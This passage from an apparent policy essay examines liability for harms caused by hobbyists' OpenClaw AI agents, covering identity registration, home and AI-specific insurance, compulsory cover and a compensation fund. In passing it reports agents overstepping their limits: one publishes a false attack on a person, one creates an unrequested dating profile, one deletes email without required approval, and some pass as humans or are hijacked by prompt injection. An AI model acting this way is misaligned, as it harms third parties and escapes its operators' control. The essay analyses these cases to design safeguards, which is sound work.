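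The operator could delete the identifier and create another in a minute. A website can discourage this by giving new identifiers few privileges, or by accepting only those backed by an issuer that allows one per person. This limit would make it much harder for a banned operator to return under a new identifier. Chan and colleagues note that a credential from such an issuer could show that a real person is responsible without revealing who.

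A registered operator could also lend an identifier to a friend or sell it to a scammer. Chan and colleagues expect people to hesitate to do this, because the borrower could ruin the identifier's reputation. That may be true of a programmer with years of work attached to an identifier, but probably not of someone offered $50 for one they never use.

### Agents that pass for people

Websites can refuse an unregistered agent only if they know it is an agent, and an agent that works in its operator's own browser is hard to distinguish from the operator.

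Davis Wright Tremaine points out that Warner's bill does not address an agent that controls a browser and deals with the platform "as" the user. The bill gives agents a separate way to access platforms and lets platforms check registration there, but an unregistered agent can still use the interface meant for humans. If two people send unregistered agents to buy a concert ticket, the platform may turn away the agent that identifies itself but sell to the one that does not. A strict rule against unregistered agents would therefore give operators a reason to stop their agents from identifying themselves.

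In both papers, Chan and colleagues hoped that operators might accept identification in return for a cleaner interface, because agents had trouble using web pages designed for people. In the 2025 paper, they warned that agents could soon overcome this difficulty, and by late 2026 ordinary OpenClaw agents were booking gym classes online. The special interface now has to offer advantages over the human one, such as faster responses, higher limits or permission to skip the puzzles that test for bots.

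Lawmakers could also prohibit agents from disguising themselves. MediaPost's *Bipartisan Bill Targets AI Stealth Bots* describes the Stealth Bot Prohibition Act, a House bill that would require AI-powered web crawlers, programs that collect pages automatically, to disclose their identity and purpose to websites. Such a rule could work against companies that send out millions of requests. It would be harder to enforce against an amateur whose agent visits a few pages a day, because someone would first have to notice the agent without the disclosure the rule is meant to provide.

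Refusing agents that lack a registered identifier works best where only programs can connect. A program needs a key to use a payment company's interface or to send thousands of automated messages through a telephone service. The company can require a registered identifier before issuing that key. These are also among the services where an agent can do the most damage to strangers. Refusal works least well on a blog, where anyone can type or paste a post. If MJ Rathbun had been unable to post without an identifier, the operator could have pasted the text in by hand. But the operator claimed not to have read the attack before publication, and having to paste it might have prompted them to read it.

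### Privacy and exclusion

Registration has the same dangers as any system that weakens anonymity, and identifiers add others. An attacker who learns which services an agent uses can plant a prompt injection where the agent will read it. Businesses that recognise an agent could also adjust their prices or advertising to it, even without knowing the operator's name. Chan and colleagues expect pressure to attach more information to IDs over time, which could lead companies to rank users and unfairly refuse some of them.

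An identity check also shuts people out. The World Bank estimates that about 800 million people have no official proof of identity. Teenagers may be too young to register, and people with good reasons to stay anonymous may not want a bank or post office to connect them with an agent, even if the record is sealed. If agents became the normal way to book an appointment or deal with a government office, people who can't pass the check would find those everyday tasks harder.

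Free software could suffer as well. A website has to decide which issuers to trust, and the easiest choice is a short list of large companies that vouch for their own customers. Websites everywhere might then refuse self-hosted agents but admit company-hosted ones, even if the self-hosted agents behaved better. Chan and colleagues warn that without a simple way to get IDs, people who run their own systems could lose access to services or have to use a company's agent instead. Warner's draft offers some protection. A platform that rejects an agent on security grounds must explain why and allow time to fix the problem, and the provider can appeal to the FTC. An amateur would need to understand the explanation to use this protection.

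Much of this harm depends on how widely websites demand identifiers. Chan and colleagues recommend requiring them mainly for large financial transactions and contact with strangers, and they would still let agents without one use services under tighter limits. An unregistered agent might, for example, be limited to spending $50 a day and writing to five new people. The parent's school alert, which reads one inbox and writes to one chat, would never need an identifier.

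## Insurance

Better records can help a victim find the right operator, but that operator may not have the money to pay damages. Liability insurance could cover them. In return for a regular premium, an insurer pays the damages its customer owes to other people, up to a limit. The insurer can also make customers more careful by charging less to those who take precautions or by refusing to cover those who don't.

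An insurer can pay victims reliably only if it can predict its losses and they don't all come at once. To make operators safer, it also needs a way to check what they do. Its customers need an insurable interest, meaning they would lose money if the insured event happened. An operator who expects to stay hidden has little to lose from a lawsuit, and so little reason to insure against one.

Insurers have few past losses to learn from. They work out what a policy should cover by seeing unusual claims over time, according to IAPP's *How AI liability risks are challenging the insurance landscape*. In *The New Liability Surface of AI Agents*, the actuary James Li points out a further problem specific to OpenClaw: its agents leave a thin record of what they did and behave unpredictably, so an insurer may learn little even from a known loss.

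In *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance*, Trout (2026) is less worried about missing data, because anyone can test an AI system cheaply by attacking it, which was never possible with a nuclear power plant. Trout works for a company that sells AI insurance, but the point about testing seems right. Trout worries more about the speed of change. OpenClaw's early releases came about every two days, so test results would go out of date quickly.

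### What a home policy covers

Many American home policies follow standard wording from the Insurance Services Office (ISO), which insurers can adopt or alter. ISO's *Homeowners 3* (2021) contains no exclusion for AI. It covers damages that the policyholder or a relative in the same household owes for bodily injury or property damage caused by an accident. It also covers the cost of a lawyer, even if the claim is groundless.

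Agents mostly cause other kinds of harm. The form defines property damage as physical injury to, destruction of or loss of use of "tangible property". A federal appeals court held in *America Online v. St. Paul Mercury* (2003), a case about a business policy, that a computer is tangible property but data and software are not. If an agent deleted a neighbour's family photographs, the operator's home policy would probably pay nothing. If the agent disabled a clinic's computers, the clinic could argue that it had lost the use of tangible property.

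The form excludes harm that the policyholder expected or intended, even if the actual harm is different or affects someone else. This exclusion wouldn't apply to most inattentive operators, because they expected no harm. The form also excludes harm connected with a business. A sideline that earned $5,000 or less in the year before the policy began generally doesn't count as a business, but a trade or profession does, even if the person practises it only occasionally.

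The basic policy doesn't cover libel because a false statement is neither a bodily injury nor property damage. PropertyCasualty360's *Personal Injury Coverage Analysis HO 24 82* (2022) describes an optional addition that covers libel and publications that violate someone's privacy. The addition doesn't cover a statement that the policyholder knew was false. MJ Rathbun's operator claimed not to have read the attack on Scott Shambaugh before publication, so the addition might have covered a claim by Shambaugh. An operator who read the post, saw that it was false and told the agent to publish it would not have been covered.

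Some people also buy a personal umbrella policy, which adds cover above the limits of their home and car insurance. The standard version automatically covers libel and privacy claims. ISO revised it in May 2026 to deal with cannabis, home-sharing and delivery apps, but the exclusions listed in PropertyCasualty360's *Personal Umbrella Liability Policy DL 98 01 05 26 Contract Analysis* (2026) don't mention AI or electronic data. The definitions reprinted there still limit property damage to tangible property.

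| What happens | Basic home policy | With libel and privacy cover |
|---|---|---|
| Agent deletes a neighbour's photographs | Probably not covered | Probably not covered |
| Agent accidentally disables a clinic's computers | Possibly covered | Possibly covered |
| Agent publishes a false attack the operator never read | Not covered | Probably covered |
| Operator orders an attack, knowing it is false | Not covered | Not covered |
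| Agent takes a stranger's place in a gym class | Not covered | Not covered |
| Hijacked agent sends other families' details to a stranger | Not covered | Uncertain, because the policy requires a "publication" |

These answers apply to the standard wording, and an insurer's own version may differ. Policies in other countries differ too. For example, the German insurers' association publishes model personal liability terms that cover some damage to other people's data, such as deletion by a virus the policyholder passed on.

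Even if the policy covers the harm, the victim has to find the operator before they can collect. Under the ISO form, nobody can sue the insurer over a liability claim until a court has entered a final judgment against the policyholder or the insurer has signed a settlement. The policyholder's bankruptcy doesn't release the insurer, so the policy solves the judgment-proof problem up to its limit, which is often $100,000 or $300,000.

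The form also gives operators a reason to keep their logs. A policyholder has to help the insurer obtain evidence, and the insurer can refuse to pay if the policyholder fails to help and this damages the insurer's position. An operator who deletes the server after an incident, as MJ Rathbun's operator did, could lose the cover.

### The AI exclusions of 2026

In January 2026, ISO introduced three exclusions for generative AI, which Big "I"'s *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures* describes as optional. Two apply to general liability policies, which protect businesses against claims by outsiders. One of these removes cover for bodily injury, property damage, and libel and similar claims, while the other removes cover only for libel and similar claims. The third exclusion applies to a related policy on products and completed work.

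The version of Insurance Services Office's *Exclusion* (2025) for libel and similar claims is worded very broadly. It applies to any such injury "arising out of" generative AI, which it defines as a system that is trained on data and can create content or responses, including text and code. Every language model that runs an OpenClaw agent fits this definition.

None of the three exclusions applies to household policies, and neither does an even broader one from the insurer Berkley, which is for policies covering company directors, professional mistakes and the management of employee benefits. Insurance Journal's *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (2026) quotes the insurance lawyer Alana McMullin, who expects insurers to adopt some form of AI exclusion in most types of policy. An executive at Verisk, ISO's parent company, didn't know how many insurers had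 adopted the ISO exclusions by July.

Home insurers currently cover some harm by agents only because their policies don't mention it, and their premiums probably don't account for the risk. If claims start to arrive, insurers could charge for the risk or exclude it, as they already exclude business activities. An exclusion would remove cover for an agent's libel from careful and careless operators alike, and victims could recover only what the operators own.

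### Agent insurance is for businesses

Insurers sell policies designed for AI agents. According to PYMNTS's *Big Insurance Backs Away From AI Risk and Startups Rush In*, the reinsurer Munich Re and start-ups such as Armilla offer separate AI liability policies with limits between $2 million and $50 million. Annual premiums range from a few hundred dollars to several hundred thousand.

The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), where Trout works, combines insurance with a safety standard called AIUC-1. The standard has 51 requirements in six areas, as ElevenLabs' *What is AIUC-1?* explains, and testers put each agent through thousands of simulated attacks. Coverager's *Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company raises $15 million* reports that AIUC sells AI companies policies that cover losses of up to $50 million.

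ElevenLabs, which makes AI voice agents, was the first company with a policy based on AIUC-1. Its agents went through 5,835 tests in 14 categories of risk, and some of the tests involved prompt injection. One ElevenLabs customer got its own agent certified in four weeks. At its early pace, OpenClaw would have had about 13 new releases in that time. An insurer could more realistically test one long-term support version with fixed settings, then cover anyone who ran it unchanged.

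In November 2026, the insurer Cowbell launched a policy for small and medium-sized American businesses, as Insurance Journal's *Cowbell to Offer Standalone AI Liability Insurance for US SMEs* (2026) reports. It covers the business's own losses and claims by others. *Cowbell launches AI liability cover for small firms* (Bacudo, 2026) lists the events that trigger it, including an agent exceeding its authority, acting without a required approval, exposing data, or falling for an attacker's manipulation. Amateurs face similar problems. Jack Luo's agent arguably exceeded its authority by creating a dating profile, and Summer Yue's deleted her email without the approval she had required.

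But neither of them could have bought this policy for a personal agent. No insurer appears to sell private individuals liability cover designed for software agents. Some sell home cyber insurance, but it mainly covers the customer's own losses, such as the cost of repairing a hacked computer. The nearest consumer product may be a British policy for humanoid robots that covers theft, damage, liability and malfunctions, described in Beinsure's *Tokio Marine HCC launches first humanoid robot home insurance* (2026). Home insurers have always priced injuries like those a robot could cause by knocking over a visitor.

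### What a premium might cost

Suppose that one in every 1,000 operators faces a successful claim each year and that the average claim is $20,000. The expected loss per operator is

1/1,000 × $20,000 = $20 a year

The insurer also has to pay for lawyers, sales and any checks on the agent. All the figures in this table are illustrative.

| Part of the annual premium | Separate policy, with a person checking the settings | Addition to a home policy, with an automatic check |
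|---|---|---|
| Expected claims | $20 | $20 |
| Lawyers and claims handling | $8 | $8 |
| Selling and billing | $20 | $3 |
| Checking the agent's settings | $25 | $2 |
| Profit and reserves | $7 | $3 |
| Total | $80 | $36 |

Most of the $80 doesn't go toward claims, which helps explain why insurers prefer businesses that spend thousands. The automatic check could use OpenClaw's own security audit and send the insurer only the results, such as whether the sandbox is on. Trout describes how cyber insurers now scan their customers' systems continuously instead of relying on annual questionnaires, as they once did. Scanning a home agent from outside would reveal little, so the operator would have to let the software report on its own settings, and someone who can edit the software can also falsify those reports.

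If an insurer charges every operator the same premium without checking how careful they are, careful operators may leave. Suppose that 10% of operators are careless and cost $110 a year each in claims, while the other 90% cost $10 each. The premium needed to cover claims is $20, so careful operators pay twice what they cost. If half of them cancel, the premium rises to about $28, which gives the rest more reason to cancel.

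A reliable check would let the insurer charge careful operators $10 and careless ones $110. Because careless operators would pay the extra $100 every year, whether or not anyone was harmed, it is a much stronger incentive than the expected sanction for leaving an agent unwatched, which was calculated earlier from other invented figures as $1.50 a year. But unless insurance is required, careless operators can avoid the higher price by going without it.

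The $20 expected loss is also low partly because many victims never make a claim. If only one victim in ten can currently find the operator, tracing every operator would raise the expected loss to $200. Making operators easier to trace would therefore help victims but make insurance much more expensive.

### When one flaw hits 100,000 agents

An insurer with 100,000 such customers expects 100 claims a year, costing a total of $2 million. If the claims are independent, the total varies little from year to year. In about 95 years out of 100, there will be between 80 and 120 claims, and 120 would cost $2.4 million.

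Agents that share the same software don't fail independently. Suppose that attackers exploit one OpenClaw flaw on all 100,000 machines in a weekend, and that 5% of the hijacked agents cause a $20,000 claim. The insurer then owes

100,000 × 5% × $20,000 = $100 million

That equals 50 years of what it collects to cover expected claims. Signing up more OpenClaw operators wouldn't help, because the same flaw would affect them too.

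If such an attack happens once every 20 years on average, it adds $50 a year to each operator's expected loss. The insurer also has to keep about $100 million available. If investors want 5% a year for risking that money, on top of what it earns in safe investments, this costs another $50 per operator. The premium rises from $36 to $136, and $100 of that covers an attack that may never happen.

Insurers can spread some of this risk by buying cover from reinsurers, who combine it with unrelated risks such as storms. Insurers can also cap their total payout for any one flaw. With a cap of $20 million, each victim in this example would receive 20 cents for every dollar of damage.

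Insurers may also stop selling cover for agents. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, which cost them $32.5 billion according to Trout, insurers quickly limited terrorism cover or withdrew from it, and the US government had to share the losses. Governments might do the same for agents, but taxpayers would then be paying for damage caused by hobbyists' agents.

### The case for compulsory cover

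Compulsory insurance would cover even operators who could not pay damages themselves, so victims who won in court would be paid. It would also stop careful operators from leaving the insurance pool and make operators pay for some of the risk in advance. Someone who installed an agent out of curiosity and forgot about it might switch it off when the bill arrived.

One criticism of insurance is that insured people take less care because someone else will pay. Trout accepts this but argues that insurance can still reduce harm where people already had too little reason to be careful. That describes most amateurs, who face almost no chance of paying for the harm they cause.

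Insurers may also do little to improve safety. Trout cites Daniel Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff, who doubt that liability insurers will price AI cover in ways that encourage companies to reduce risks. In a supporting example from Trout, insurers provided lawyers after some cyberattacks who kept investigators from sharing their findings with the customer, so as not to create evidence of negligence. An insurer of home agents might similarly prefer agents that keep few logs. A law that made insurance compulsory could prevent this by also requiring logs.

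Trout's best examples of insurers improving safety involve either a small number of customers or a standard product. Insurers inspect nuclear plants, and they once paid for safety standards for electrical equipment, which protected people who knew nothing about wiring. Insurers couldn't inspect a million home agents, but they could fund tests of OpenClaw's default settings.

Compulsory insurance could also act as a ban, because nobody could legally run an agent if no insurer sold the required policy. If insurers did sell it, the parent with the school alert might pay $136 a year to insure a tool that reads one sender's emails. Lawmakers could reduce this problem by requiring insurance only for agents that can spend money, publish or contact strangers.

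Legislators would also have to decide whether insurers must pay for deliberate harm. Ordinary policies exclude it, so victims of malicious operators would get nothing from the insurer. British motor insurance protects victims in this situation. In *Hardy v Motor Insurers' Bureau* (1964), the Court of Appeal held that the victim of an uninsured driver could recover compensation even though the driver had caused the injury deliberately.

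### Why it works better for cars

Nearly every American state requires drivers to have insurance, but the Insurance Research Council, an industry group, estimated that 15.4% of American drivers were uninsured in 2023. It based the estimate on accident claims because no complete list of uninsured drivers exists. The rate was under 6% in Maine and over 28% in Mississippi, so compliance depends on more than the legal requirement.

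Britain checks more systematically. Since 2011, the authorities have compared the national register of vehicles with a database of insurance policies, and the registered keeper of an uninsured car can be fined even if nobody is driving it, unless the keeper has declared it off the road. Police cameras also read number plates and check them against the database. The Motor Insurers' Bureau has estimated that about 300,000 vehicles in use are uninsured, less than 1% of the total. This figure counts vehicles, so it isn't directly comparable with the American one, but the difference is large.

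The number plate makes this possible because it connects a car to a policy without anyone identifying the driver. An agent has nothing similar unless operators or their agents are registered. Even then, compliance would probably be much lower than for cars. Only about half of American drone hobbyists seem to have registered when registration cost $5 for three years, and insurance at $36 a year would cost more than twenty times as much per year.

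### Cover bought by a gatekeeper

A company that operators already pay could buy one policy for all its customers. The ElevenLabs policy comes close, since Coverager's *ElevenLabs secures AI agent insurance* reports that it can cover agents deployed by the company's customers. A model provider could do the same for people who connect OpenClaw to its models. A $36 annual premium would add $3 to a $20 monthly subscription. Allowing for a disaster like the one above would raise that $3 to more than $11.

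Careful operators couldn't leave the pool without leaving the provider, and nobody would have to sell policies one by one. The provider would also have a new reason to act against harmful agents, because its premium would rise with its customers' claims. It could pass this incentive on to operators by charging less to those who require approval before their agents publish anything or spend money.

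A victim might not need the operator's name to make a claim. If the agent carried an identifier, the insurer could ask the provider whether the agent had been using its model at the time, then pay a valid claim while the operator stayed pseudonymous. Without an identifier, the victim wouldn't know which provider to ask. If an agent switched between three providers, each provider's insurer could argue that another should pay, so the policies would need a rule for sharing claims.

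Insurance bought through a provider would not cover people who run an open-weight model at home. If only one provider added $11 a month for insurance, it would lose customers to its rivals. A law could require all large providers to buy insurance, though customers could still switch to a foreign provider.

### A fund for victims of unknown operators

In Britain, the Motor Insurers' Bureau compensates people injured by hit-and-run drivers who are never found. A levy on motor insurers funds this compensation, and insured drivers pay for it through their premiums.

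A similar fund for agents could collect a levy from model providers and hosting companies. If a million operators caused 2,000 untraceable harms a year and the fund paid an average of $5,000 for each, claims would total $10 million. Staff and investigations might add $2 million, bringing the total to $12 million a year, or $12 per operator. People who run everything at home would pay nothing, but their victims could still claim from the fund.

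The fund would have to decide whether an agent caused the harm. A car accident leaves an injured person and often a witness, whereas a deleted folder could be the work of an agent, a human hacker or the owner. Someone could also use their own agent to damage their files and then claim to be a victim. To limit this kind of fraud, the British scheme normally pays for property damaged by an untraced vehicle only if someone was also seriously injured. An agent fund might start by covering losses that a third party can confirm, such as a clinic's repair bills.

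Money is also a poor remedy for some victims. Shambaugh mainly wanted the agent shut down, and a payment wouldn't have removed a false accusation from search results.

A flat levy gives individual operators no reason to take more care, but the fund could try to recover its payments from them. It would be better at this than most victims. Someone who lost $300 won't pay a lawyer to find the operator, but a fund with 40 such complaints about the same account could ask a court for the records once and recover $12,000.
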